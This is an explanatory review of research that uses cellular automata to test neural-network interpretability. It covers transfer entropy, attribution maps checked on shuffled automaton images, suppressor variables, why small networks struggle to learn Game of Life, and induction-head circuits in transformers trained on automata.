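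Rupe and Crutchfield argue that attempts to locate storage and flow in automata with such measures are still at an early stage. They cite a 2016 critique of transfer entropy by James, Barnett and Crutchfield, and a 2017 paper by James and Crutchfield on dependence among several variables. Crutchfield co-wrote all three papers and helped develop the competing method, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic above.

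Lizier and colleagues consider both versions of transfer entropy useful and the difference between them informative. High complete transfer with no apparent transfer indicates that other sources are obscuring a neighbour's contribution, a pattern they suggest may be typical of chaotic rules. Comparing the two versions can detect joint action but doesn't show how much each source contributed. This matters less for finding gliders. In rule 110, maps of the two versions' positive values were almost identical, because the neighbour on the glider's side supplies most of the information by itself.

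Critics have also reported cases where transfer entropy gives wrong results. Smirnov demonstrated one in 2013, which *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) attributes to an incomplete description of the receiver's past. The same mistake can make transfer appear where there is none, or reverse its apparent direction. It also explains why *k* = 1 failed on rule 110. A longer history helps, but no fixed length is always enough, because an encounter with a glider can affect a cell indefinitely. Each extra step doubles the number of possible histories, which reaches 65,536 at *k* = 16, and the run must contain enough examples of each to estimate its probabilities.

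ARC's two sensors would be a harder case than any of these. Lizier and colleagues warn that transfer entropy is meaningful only for sources that can influence the receiving cell directly, and that for other sources it may reflect correlation rather than transfer. Sensor A is far outside B's neighbourhood. If A's firing improved predictions of B 100 steps later, the reason might be a glider or shared activity in the region. Shared activity could not explain the improvement if B's own recent firings already indicated how active the region was.

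## Attribution maps tested on images made by automata

When a network is trained on pictures of automaton runs, attribution maps are meant to show which parts of a picture its answer depends on. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) tested these maps on automata most directly, in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*. They damaged parts of each picture, so they knew roughly where the useful pattern was.

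### Telling a run from a shuffled copy

Stacking the successive rows of a one-dimensional automaton, oldest at the top, turns a run into an image. Lei and colleagues started each run from a random row with its ends joined, and stopped when the image was square. They then made a copy of each image with its pixels in random order. A network had to tell the runs from the shuffled copies. A run and its copy have the same number of live cells, so counting them doesn't help. The difference is that each pixel in a run follows from the three above it, a relation that shuffling destroys.

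Lei and colleagues used VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet, three convolutional networks already trained to classify photographs. They either fine-tuned the networks, changing only the last layers, or retrained them completely. With rule 30, VGG19 became nearly perfect either way in fewer than 100 passes through the training images.

Larger rule tables were harder to learn. With *n* states and *k* neighbours, a table has *n*^(*k*+1) rows, and Lei and colleagues measured difficulty by the logarithm of that number:

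```
S = ln(number of rows) = (k + 1) ln n
```

S is the natural log of the number of rows in a rule table, so an elementary rule, which has eight rows, has an S of 2.08. The experiments covered two to six states and two to 20 neighbours, with five random rules for each combination, and used 4,000 runs and 4,000 copies per rule for training. Accuracy was high for small tables and fell sharply towards chance as S approached 10, or about 22,000 rows. With complete retraining, accuracy still fell, but at larger table sizes.

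A network's performance depends on more than table size. A fine-tuned VGG19 made mistakes on four elementary rules that can produce chaotic patterns, although complete retraining gave perfect results on all 256 rules. An earlier study, *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some* (2019), measured how faint an automaton's texture could be before ResNet-18 missed it. For the irregular rules 22, 30, 75 and 101, an ideal observer needed only about a third of the contrast that the network did.

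Elementary rules are good for testing attribution maps because the networks learn them well. A bad map is then less likely to result from a network's failure to learn the task.

### How the methods score a pixel

Most of the methods Lei and colleagues tested use the gradient, which is how fast the network's output changes as a pixel's value changes slightly. The others change the image and record how the output changes.

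| Method | Score for each pixel |
|---|---|
| Saliency | The size of the gradient, ignoring its sign |
| Input × gradient | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on the way from a baseline image to the real one, multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline |
| Gradient SHAP | A similar average over a few random points, which approximates Shapley values |
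| Deconvolution | A signal sent backwards through the network, keeping only its positive parts |
| Guided backpropagation | The same, but only through units that were active for this image |
| Occlusion | The change in output when a small patch covers the pixel |
| LIME | The pixel's weight in a simple linear model fitted to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image |
| Feature permutation | The change in output when the pixel takes its value from another image |

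A baseline is an image that stands for "nothing there". Lei and colleagues used an image of zeros as the baseline for integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and occlusion.

### The four quadrants

For the attribution test, Lei and colleagues divided images of 50 × 50 pixels into four quadrants. They left one intact, shuffled the rows in the second, the columns in the third, and both in the fourth. They trained on 8,000 images per rule and used 2,000 each for validation and testing. Test accuracy was close to 100 per cent despite the shuffling.

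They then computed maps for 13 runs and 12 shuffled copies per rule, using only rules on which the network was more than 90 per cent accurate. The final averages cover about 1,000 images of runs that the network identified with at least 90 per cent confidence.

A map unaffected by the pattern would give each quadrant about 25 per cent of the credit. Lei and colleagues expected the intact quadrant to get the most and the one with both rows and columns shuffled to get the least. They also expected the quadrant with only its rows shuffled to rank above the one with only its columns shuffled, because the rule updates a whole row at a time. They compared methods by signal-to-noise ratio, the intact quadrant's share divided by that of the quadrant with both shuffled.

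With the quadrants in fixed places, every gradient-based method except deconvolution passed on VGG19. Several had ratios of about 5, especially after complete retraining. On retrained GoogleNet and ResNet18, only two methods passed. Occlusion, LIME and feature permutation all failed.

A ratio of 5 does not determine the intact quadrant's share, which could be anything from 31 to 62.5 per cent if the two partly shuffled quadrants fall between the others.

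Lei and colleagues also placed the quadrants at random in each image. Ratios fell for all methods, but less for fully retrained networks. Deconvolution's ratio was close to 1. Guided backpropagation did best, followed by saliency and input × gradient. In fine-tuned networks, only the intact quadrant now received more than its chance share.

The random layout is the better test because the fixed layout always put the intact quadrant at the top left, a corner that fine-tuned VGG19 favoured anyway. Some rules also spread live cells unevenly. Under Rule 0, for instance, every cell below the first row is dead. Input × gradient assigns zero attribution to any pixel whose value is 0, so with the fixed layout it would assign zero to the bottom quadrants, whatever the network had learned.

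### What a shuffled quadrant still contains

We know which quadrant is intact, but how much information the other three contain depends on the rule. Under rule 204, for example, every cell keeps its state, so runs consist of vertical stripes. Reordering the rows changes nothing because they are all the same, and reordering the columns produces another valid set of stripes.

Lei and colleagues give two descriptions of the last quadrant, one in which all its pixels are shuffled and one in which its rows and columns are shuffled. If whole rows and columns were reordered, all four quadrants of a rule 204 image would be equally informative, and a correct map could give each 25 per cent. If every pixel were moved independently, the last quadrant would contain only noise.

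Rule 90 has the opposite problem. From a random start, each row within a quadrant is a string of independent fair coin flips, so the only evidence of the rule is how each row follows from the one above. Shuffling 25 rows preserves, on average, only about one of the 24 original updates, so the quadrant with shuffled rows is almost as uninformative as the one with everything shuffled. Yet Lei and colleagues use rule 90 to illustrate the expected ranking, and describe the maps as giving shuffled rows the second-highest credit. The network may have detected the few surviving updates, or the maps may have been wrong about the network.

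The test is also coarse, because a map that assigned all its credit to one arbitrary pixel of the intact quadrant would get a perfect score. We can't grade the map pixel by pixel, because hundreds of updates in that quadrant support the same answer and the network needs only some of them.

This redundancy may explain why the local methods failed. A rule 90 quadrant of 25 × 25 cells contains 552 complete updates, and flipping one interior cell breaks only three. If a network classifies the quadrant as a run with near certainty, that flip should hardly change its output. Lei and colleagues' occlusion patches covered three pixels, whereas a patch as large as a quadrant would have removed all the intact updates at once. They conclude that local methods are "utterly inadequate", but the result seems to be evidence mainly against methods that make small changes to an image with many redundant causes.

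Feature permutation had a further handicap because Lei and colleagues computed scores in batches of five images. If a pixel is equally likely to be live or dead and takes its value from a random image in the batch, possibly its own, it stays the same 60 per cent of the time.

### Networks and the easiest pattern

A network may also ignore a quadrant that it could have used, and a correct map then gives that quadrant no credit. In the random layout, the partly shuffled quadrants lost their credit, and Lei and colleagues think this was more likely because the networks stopped using them than because the methods became less sensitive. An experimenter could check this by replacing the intact quadrant with noise and seeing whether the network still recognised the run.

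They prefer the first explanation because of experiments on shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy clue instead of the intended pattern. In one experiment, Lei and colleagues kept a central square of each image intact and shuffled the rest. For elementary rules, accuracy hardly fell until the square had almost vanished, but for rules with tables of about 2,000 rows, accuracy fell steadily as the square shrank.

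In another experiment, one rule generated the left part of each image and a second rule generated the right part, with the image split either 50/50 or 80/20. GoogleNet was about as accurate as it was on the easier rule alone, wherever that rule appeared and even when it filled only a fifth of the image. When both rules were moderately hard, the network did worse than on the easier one alone, although it had more evidence.

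Lei and colleagues conclude that the simplest strongly predictive pattern attracts the training process. The experiment supports this less well than it seems to, because of how they paired the rules:

| Easier rule (S) | Harder rule (S) |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | 18.02 |
| 5.49 | 14.28 |
| 7.69 | 11.78 |
| 9.01 | 10.40 |
| 9.70 | 9.89 |

These are five of the nine pairs, and the other four are similar. The harder rule always has an S of at least 9.89, about where the networks begin to fail even on a single rule. In most pairs, the network could learn at most one of the two patterns. A better test would pair an elementary rule with one whose S is around 6, then remove the easier half of the image after training.

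The drop in accuracy for the closest pairs is still interesting, because a network that combined both halves should have done at least as well as with one half alone.

### When zero is a real state

An image of zeros is a natural baseline for photographs, where it means black. In an automaton, it means every cell is dead, which is a state the rule acts on like any other. Input × gradient gives a dead cell no credit because it multiplies the gradient by the cell's value, 0. Integrated gradients also gives it no credit, since the cell doesn't differ from the baseline. Covering a dead cell with zeros has no effect.

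Rule 90 shows how much this can matter. To use gradients, we need a formula that also works for values between 0 and 1, such as L + R − 2LR. Integrated gradients then gives these scores:

| L, R | Next state | Scores for L and R, baseline 0 | Scores for L and R, baseline ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | −¼, −¼ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | ¼, ¼ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | ¼, ¼ |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | −¼, −¼ |

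Both cells matter in every row. But with a baseline of 0, a dead cell never gets credit, and two live cells get none because their effects cancel. With a baseline of ½, both cells always get equal credit, and the scores match the Shapley values for this rule.

A trained network may behave differently from the formula between 0 and 1. A baseline of ½ also has a drawback, since it makes the method use grey images of a kind the network never saw in training. Rescaling the states to −1 and +1, with a baseline of 0, has the same effect and the same drawback.

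The zero baseline probably does less harm in the quadrant test. Shuffling within a quadrant keeps its number of live cells, so with random placement each quadrant loses credit for about the same number of dead cells. A cell-by-cell test would have to deal with this lost credit first.

Lee and colleagues isolate this problem in their hand-built networks. In one test, the output depends on an input whose value is 0, as a prediction about a patient might depend on a heart rate of 0. Input × gradient had a mean squared error of 11.9, while integrated gradients had no error. The formula for integrated gradients can give credit to an input of 0 only if that input's baseline is not 0. For their Boolean tests, Lee and colleagues code false as −1 and true as +1, so neither value is 0.

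Attribution maps of photographs can depend on coding in the same way. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a pale watermark to some of the images. In the usual coding, where bright pixels have high values, all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area extra credit. The researchers then trained and tested networks on the same pictures with the coding reversed, so that 0 meant white. Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the layers, gave the area less credit than when it had no watermark. Integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of training. Deconvolution and another version of relevance propagation still gave it more.

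Automata would allow an exact version of this check. Swapping 0 and 1 turns rule 30 into rule 135, and every run of either rule into a run of the other. If a network performs equally well on both rules but the credit a method assigns moves from live cells to dead ones, the method is responding partly to which state is labeled 1. Lei and colleagues' test doesn't include this comparison.

### Credit for whatever stands out

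Clark and colleagues were mainly testing whether attribution maps show what a network has learned. They trained networks on three sets of images:

| Training images | Watermark on dogs | Watermark on cats |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% |

The watermark helps to identify the animal only in the first set. The first network used it, since its score on a standard accuracy measure (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the test images came from the balanced set. If the maps showed what the networks had learned, they should have given the watermark much more credit in the first network than in the second.

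In all three networks, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average credit when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in credit, depending on the method, while the type of training, confounded or balanced, explained only 2 or 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, gave similar maps.

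This is strong evidence that these methods can't identify a shortcut by themselves, at least at their default settings and on the one kind of convolutional network that Clark and colleagues tested. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresented the networks. The network trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 on the confounded ones, so watermarks affected its output. The balanced network may have used the watermark's pixels to cancel its effect on the picture underneath. A flip test on the watermarked area would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

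Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result with convolutional networks trained on shapes and dinosaurs placed on textured backgrounds. The maps assigned about 95 per cent of the credit to the objects when the backgrounds were unrelated to them, but only about 50 per cent when certain backgrounds tended to go with certain objects. The maps therefore changed with what the networks could learn. However, the two figures also came from different sets of test images, whereas Clark and colleagues compared networks on identical images.

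Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the useful features don't stand out. Images made by rule 90 do this unusually well. Half the pixels are live in both the intact and the shuffled quadrants, and touching pixels are equally likely to match or differ. A standard edge filter, which compares four times a pixel's value with the sum of its four neighbours, therefore has the same average response everywhere and would give each quadrant 25 per cent of the total. Brightness and edges therefore can't explain why guided backpropagation favours the intact quadrant of a rule 90 image, as it does in Lei and colleagues' example.

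Other rules don't have this advantage. In the stripes of rule 204, the edge filter's average response is half what it is after all the pixels are shuffled, so a method that follows edges would favour the noise. An average over many rules combines these cases, so reporting the ratio for each rule would be more informative.

### Suppressor variables

Some inputs help a network even though they are unrelated to the answer. Suppose one pixel's brightness is the sum of a shape and the general lighting, and a background pixel shows only the lighting. Subtracting the background pixel from the first is the best way to detect the shape, but the background pixel alone contains no information about the shape. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another measurement.

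The gradients for the two pixels are equal in size but opposite in sign. This correctly describes the network, which uses both pixels, but it is misleading about the data if someone concludes that background lighting indicates the shape. A doctor who reads a map of a scan that way might look for disease in the wrong place.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a causal explanation of the effect. The first pixel is a collider, meaning that both the shape and the lighting affect it. Shape and lighting are independent, but they become related once we know how bright the first pixel is. If the lighting is strong, it probably accounts for the brightness, so a shape is less likely. A method that analyzes inputs together detects this relation.

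Scoring each input separately would avoid crediting suppressors, but, as *cc-Shapley* points out, it would miss inputs that matter only in combination, like rule 90's left and right cells.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark around suppressors. Each image of 64 × 64 pixels shows T-shaped or L-shaped pieces, like those in the game Tetris, on a noisy background. The benchmark has four tasks:

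- In the linear task, a T at the top left has to be told from an L at the bottom right.
- In the multiplicative task, the pieces are in the same places but multiply the background instead of adding to it.
- In the moving task, the pieces appear at random positions and in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, both pieces are in every image, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

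Each task comes with backgrounds of independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors, because a pixel just outside a piece shares noise with the pixels inside it. Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on up to three kinds of network, using only networks that were at least 80 per cent accurate. One of their measures was the share of credit each method gave to the pieces.

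Smoothed noise usually led to worse scores than independent noise, and the share of credit dropped most clearly in the moving task. With smoothed backgrounds, an edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving and XOR tasks. No method was best overall, and networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

Some of these results depend on how noticeable the pieces were. To reach the required accuracy in the moving task, Clark and colleagues had to make the pieces stand out strongly from the background, which also helps an edge filter. They acknowledge this limitation. They also allow that a network may use only some of a piece's pixels, and the share of credit on the pieces doesn't penalise a map for leaving out the rest.

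The more basic disagreement is about what a map should show. Clark and colleagues count credit for a suppressor as a false positive because they want maps to identify features that are related to the answer. Someone who wants to know what the network computes should count that credit as correct. The first standard can't apply to single pixels in their XOR task, since no pixel by itself is related to the class. Clark and colleagues count the pieces as important because they built the classes from them.

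Lei and colleagues' images raise the same issue for nearly every pixel, because a run and its shuffled copy differ in how pixels fit together. But their quadrants don't test for suppressors, because an intact quadrant has no added noise that a network could use other parts of the image to remove. One could add such a test by flipping random cells in a run and recording the flips in a separate part of the image. The record would help a network restore the run but wouldn't show whether the image contained one.

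Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) set out in *EXACT* to collect benchmarks of this kind on one platform with automatic scoring. One benchmark places artificial lesions on real brain scans. Another uses 8 × 8 pixel images in which a distracting pattern overlaps the useful one in a single corner, so the exact source of the suppression is clear.

Researchers have also tried to correct the maps. In the lighting example, the network uses the background pixel, but its output is unrelated to that pixel, so replacing each weight with a measure of how the pixel varies with the output would remove the suppressor's credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to non-linear networks. Its method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation around one image, such as LIME's, and converts the weights into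 measures of this kind. After extensive tuning on XAI-TRIS, it consistently outperformed the other methods and gave less false credit on the non-linear tasks. However, the tuning relied on knowing the true pixels, which would not be known on a real problem.

### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

Lei and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and described vision transformers as an open question. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. No one appears to have published a quadrant test of a vision transformer, but other experiments suggest the results would differ.

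In Lee and colleagues' test with unrelated backgrounds, about 70 per cent of a vision transformer's credit fell on the object, compared with about 95 per cent for the convolutional network. The researchers suggest that transformers have a weaker built-in tendency to combine nearby pixels. The transformers were also slightly less accurate, at 82 per cent compared with 86, so part of the difference may come from what the networks had learned. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi plant clues in the position and brightness of parts of an image to compare how much the two kinds of network rely on shortcuts.

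*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, applied 13 attribution methods to one convolutional network and seven transformers or related designs, using the same 1,000 photographs. It ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only 0.17 between the convolutional network and one of the transformers with a simplified form of attention.

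Their results also show why the chance level matters. The boxes were so large that a random point would land inside one about 60 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions using a network's late layers, got a perfect score on three networks. When Nishankar and colleagues instead measured how much of its credit fell within the object's exact outline, it scored between 51 and 60 per cent, against a chance level of 18 per cent. Saliency got 44 per cent on the convolutional network and 30 per cent on a standard vision transformer.

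These figures don't show whether the networks used the object. A transformer that recognised a boat partly from the water should produce a map that extends beyond the boat, and that map would score lower on this measure. Automaton images could reduce this uncertainty, because an experimenter can remove every trace of the rule from the surroundings. The experimenter would still need a separate test to establish which of the remaining evidence the transformer used.

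## Looking for the rule inside networks trained on an automaton

The image classifiers tested with attribution maps only had to recognise a run. Researchers have also trained networks to predict an automaton's next state and searched their weights and activity for the rule. This search makes sense only if the network has learned the rule, and many networks that could represent the rule never learn it.

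### Two networks built by hand

Hand-built networks suggest what an inspector might find in a trained one. Gilpin's most direct construction uses one filter for each three-by-three pattern that leads to a live cell. A filter multiplies the nine cells by nine weights, then sums the results and a constant, the bias. For a pattern with *n* live cells, the weights are 1 at the live cells and large negative numbers at the dead ones, and the bias is −(*n* − 1). An exact match gives *n* − (*n* − 1) = 1. If a live cell is missing, the result is 0 or less, and an extra live cell makes it strongly negative. A ReLU then turns negative numbers into 0, so only an exact match gives a nonzero output. Life needs 140 of these filters, because 140 of the 512 possible patterns lead to a live cell.

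Springer and Kenyon's hand-set network needs only two. Write *N* for the number of live neighbours and *C* for the centre cell:

```
a = ReLU(N + C/10 − 3)
b = ReLU(N + C − 2)
next state = ReLU(b − 10a)
```

| C | N | a | b | b − 10a | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Live |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −8 | Dead |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Live |
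| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | Live |
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | Dead |

Unit *b* turns on when there are enough live cells, and *a* cancels it when there are too many. One filter adds a tenth of the centre cell's value to the neighbour count and the other counts all nine cells equally, so neither counts only the neighbours.

### Why small networks seldom learn Life

Few of the networks that Springer and Kenyon trained with this architecture learned Life, and success depended on small details of the starting weights. When they took starting weights that had worked, flipped the sign of one and trained again, about 20 per cent of the new runs failed. When they flipped one sign in a network that had already learned Life and resumed training, about 90 per cent failed. Training on boards with 35 per cent of cells live raised the success rate of new networks from 4.7 to 14 per cent. Predicting several steps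 at once was much harder, and for three or more steps, even networks 24 times as wide as necessary learned the task less than half the time.

Springer and Kenyon connect this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that training succeeds when some part of the network happens to start near a solution. Wider networks contain more such parts, so on this view the remedy is to use a larger network.

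Changing the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, works better. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the small architecture and tried ten activation functions, with 16 runs each. No ReLU network learned Life, which is consistent with the earlier success rate of 4.7 per cent, at which all 16 runs would fail almost half the time. Networks that squared the sum had the same number of weights, 25, and succeeded in 94 per cent of runs. In a larger experiment, all 128 runs succeeded with a second-degree polynomial whose coefficients were also trained.

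Ahmed and Davis suspected that ReLU suits Life badly because its output never falls as its input rises. A Life cell needs neither too few live neighbours nor too many, and a parabola can express this directly. The number 2*N* + *C* is 5, 6 or 7 exactly when the next state is live, so one filter and one parabola are enough:

```
2.5 − (2N + C − 6)²   is positive if the cell will be live
                      and negative if it will be dead
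```

This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of ReLU with an adjustable slope for negative inputs also succeeded in all 128 runs in one set-up, even though it only occasionally learned a shape that rises and falls.

The polynomial networks also ended up with a wide range of weights, while the weights of those with adjustable slopes formed a few clusters. Two networks that have both learned Life may therefore have quite different weights. Ahmed and Davis counted a run as successful if it was perfect on 304 test boards. These networks see only nine cells at a time, so testing all 512 possible neighbourhoods would have been easy and more rigorous.

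### Accurate cells and failed rollouts

Networks have a harder task when the rule changes from run to run and they must infer it from the frames they see. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, tested this with the 262,144 rules that depend only on a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. They trained networks on half the rules and tested them on the other half. Each network saw eight frames of an 8 × 8 board with opposite edges joined, then predicted the next eight, building each frame on the ones before. This prediction, called a rollout, counted as correct only if all 512 cells were right. Guo and Liu kept only runs whose first eight frames contained every combination of cell state and neighbour count needed later, so the network always had enough information to predict the rest.

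A convolutional network predicted 96.3 per cent of cells correctly one frame ahead, but completed only 18.9 per cent of rollouts. A diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines all eight frames together, completed none. Guo and Liu also retrained LifeGPT, a transformer that Jaime Berkovich and Markus Buehler had designed to predict Life. Its three runs got between 99.8 and 99.99 per cent of cells right, but completed 47, 51 and 95 per cent of rollouts.

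Part of the gap comes from multiplying per-cell probabilities. If errors are independent and each cell is right with probability 0.999, all 512 cells are right with probability 0.999⁵¹², or about 0.6, so about two in five rollouts contain a mistake.

| Accuracy per cell | Chance of 512 correct cells, if errors are independent |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 60% |
| 99.8% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.6% |
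| 96.3% | 4 in a billion |

The convolutional network did far better than the last row, so its errors can't be independent. It must have handled some runs perfectly and others badly. Some runs are also easy, since a predictor that ignores all the evidence about the rule still completes 4.1 per cent of rollouts. Per-cell accuracy of 96.3 per cent doesn't distinguish a network that has learned most of every rule from one that has learned all of some rules, and someone inspecting the network would look for different things in each case.

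The convolutional network had access to the whole board in all eight frames, and training it five times as long barely helped. Guo and Liu argue that it failed to connect each neighbourhood with its outcome because the two are in different frames. They replaced its first layers with filters that span two adjacent frames, so that one filter covered both, and the new network completed 99.7 per cent of rollouts. They then inspected the networks from the runs that still made errors and found that each lacked a detector for one of the two rarest cases in the rule table, each of which applies to about 0.2 per cent of cells.

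### Errors at the edge of the board

Guo and Liu found the cause of another failure by looking at where the errors occurred. A transformer processes the board as a sequence of tokens, here one per cell and 64 per frame. For each token, an attention head scores every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. The transformer has no built-in information about which tokens are neighbours on the board, so it has to learn this from an encoding of their positions.

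With an encoding that represents only distances along the sequence, a small transformer completed 39.1 per cent of Life rollouts, even though the rule never changed. About 95 per cent of its errors were on the 28 border cells, which make up 44 per cent of the board. Guo and Liu point out that a cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is normally 65 tokens back, but only 57 back for a cell in the first column, where the board wraps around. The same arithmetic gives the other neighbours on that side:

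| Neighbour in the previous frame | Usual distance back | From the first column |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 73 | 65 |
| Left | 65 | 57 |
| Lower left | 57 | 49 |

An attention head that always looks 73, 65 and 57 tokens back reads the correct three cells when the cell being predicted is in the middle of the board. For a cell in the first column, it reads only two of them, and reads a cell two rows up in the last column instead of the lower-left neighbour.

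To test the diagnosis, Guo and Liu encoded each token's row and column separately and kept everything else the same, including the number of parameters and the starting weights. The transformer then completed every rollout in all three runs. Separate columns solve the problem because only a cell in the first column has another cell seven columns to its right, and that cell is its left neighbour. A head can therefore attend both one column left and seven columns right and will find exactly one cell, without any information about the board wrapping. Consistent with this, encodings with deliberately wrong periods also completed at least 98.4 per cent of rollouts in every run. Guo and Liu had wrongly predicted that the board's true period would do best.

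The repair is strong evidence that the encoding caused the errors, but weaker evidence about what the heads were doing. Guo and Liu caution that their argument concerns what an encoding can express, not a mechanism they located in the trained network. The result only partly extends to unseen rules. Encoding rows and columns separately raised a larger transformer's score from 82.6 to 99.3 per cent of rollouts, but the small one stayed below 18 per cent with either encoding.

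### What the layers of a large network represent

Gilpin trained 2,560 networks, each with 12 hidden layers of 100 units, on random rules. He stopped training only when they made no errors, so they had certainly learned their rules. He then showed each network all 512 neighbourhoods and recorded which units in each layer were active.

A layer's patterns carry 9 bits of information if it responds differently to each of the 512 neighbourhoods (2⁹ = 512), and 1 bit if it has sorted them into two equal groups. A network that matches templates could stay at 9 bits until the end, while one that searches like a tree, merging half of the remaining patterns at each layer, would lose 1 bit per layer. The trained networks fell between these extremes, with early layers staying near 9 bits and later ones losing information. The networks lost more information when the rule gave mostly the same output,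 and stayed closer to template matching when live and dead outputs were equally common.

This measure doesn't identify the features that a layer represents. A layer with 18 patterns might sort neighbourhoods by the state of the centre cell and the number of live neighbours, or in some other way. The measure can also detect distinctions that don't affect the output. For the rule that makes every cell dead, a network with all its weights at zero would be correct, yet Gilpin's trained networks responded to each of the 512 neighbourhoods with a different overall pattern.

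### Attention as a neighbour count

A transformer can count the live cells in a Life neighbourhood with a single attention head. Suppose that, for each cell, the head gives equal scores to the nine cells of the three-by-three block and much lower scores to all the others. Each of the nine then has a weight of about 1/9, so the weighted average of the cell states is about the number of live cells in the block divided by nine. Transformers also pass each token's own state forward, so later units receive both the total and the state of the centre cell. The centre cell's next state is live if the total is 3, or if the total is 4 and the cell is already live.

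A plot of this head's weights would show a bright three-by-three square around each cell, much like a convolutional filter. A researcher who finds such a square in a trained transformer can reasonably guess that the network counts neighbours, but the square is weaker evidence than a check of the outputs for all 512 neighbourhoods. The same square would be consistent with any of Guo and Liu's 262,144 rules, because they differ only in what the later units do with the total.

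Faint weights outside the square can matter too. Take an 8 × 8 board and a head that puts 80 per cent of its attention on the block, or 8.9 per cent on each cell, and spreads the other 20 per cent over the remaining 55 cells. Each of those gets less than 0.4 per cent, so the square would look sharp. But compare two situations in which the centre cell is dead:

| Live cells in the block | Live cells elsewhere | Weighted average | Correct next state |
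|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 0.354 | Live |
| 4 | 0 | 0.356 | Dead |

The head gives almost the same number for both, so activity elsewhere on the board could make the network get a birth wrong.

Checking the 512 neighbourhoods on an otherwise empty board would miss this error. But if the network has only one attention layer, an experimenter can replace the learned attention weights with 1/9 inside the block and 0 outside it. Each output of the altered network then depends on only nine cells, so 512 tests are enough to determine what it computes. If the replacement also leaves the outputs unchanged on ordinary boards, the original head was very probably computing a count.

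### Gathering a neighbourhood and matching it

A network that is given a new rule in every run can't store the rule in its weights, so researchers have to look for a procedure that works the rule out. In *Spatial Induction Heads*, Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) derived such a procedure mathematically and then looked for it in trained transformers.

They started from the induction head, a two-layer circuit that researchers had found in language models. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. Attention in the first layer records at B that A came before it, and attention in the second layer uses this record to find B. In an automaton, a whole neighbourhood of cells plays the role of A, and in two dimensions these cells are scattered through the token sequence, so the circuit must collect them before it can look for a match.

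For an elementary automaton, the rows follow one another in the sequence, and at the token in place *i* the network has to predict the cell at place *i* + 1 of the same row.

1. In the first layer, the token gathers four cells of the previous row, from *i* − 1 to *i* + 2. The cells at *i* − 1, *i* and *i* + 1 produced its own state. Those at *i*, *i* + 1 and *i* + 2 will produce the state it has to predict.
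2. In the second layer, the token compares the neighbourhood of the cell it has to predict with the neighbourhoods that produced earlier cells, and attends to the cells where the two match.
3. It averages the states of the matching cells.

Suppose the neighbourhood 011 has occurred nine times and produced a live cell six times, an average of 6/9. Under a deterministic rule, all nine outcomes would be the same, but Kazemian and colleagues also used random rules, in which each neighbourhood has its own unknown probability of producing a live cell. If every probability is equally likely beforehand, the best prediction is (6 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 0.64. They proved that a two-layer transformer can get as close as desired to this prediction and can be exactly right for deterministic rules.

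The proof covers two designs. The separate-heads design has one first-layer head for each cell it gathers. The single-head design gathers all the cells at once, then separates their states with a feed-forward network, which processes each token independently. Kazemian and colleagues trained both designs on elementary automata, one-dimensional automata with three states, and two-dimensional automata with five-cell neighbourhoods. They tested the trained networks on rules that weren't in the training data. When the rules were deterministic and the networks received the correct history at every step, at least 99.89 per cent of test runs contained no error.

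Guo and Liu's standard transformers did much worse on unseen rules, completing at most 85.6 per cent of rollouts on average. But the tasks differed, because Life-like rules depend on nine cells instead of three or five, and Guo and Liu counted whole rollouts, in which the network builds on its own predictions. For such rollouts, Kazemian and colleagues report only the share of correct cells, which was at least 99.99 per cent.

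With random rules, the estimate that the data support can differ from the rule that produced the data. On elementary automata, the single-head network's predictions differed from the counting formula's by 0.002 nats, a unit used here for the distance between two sets of probabilities, and from the rule's true probabilities by 0.0185 nats. The network had learned to give the estimate that the data support, which differs from the true probabilities because a short run contains few examples.

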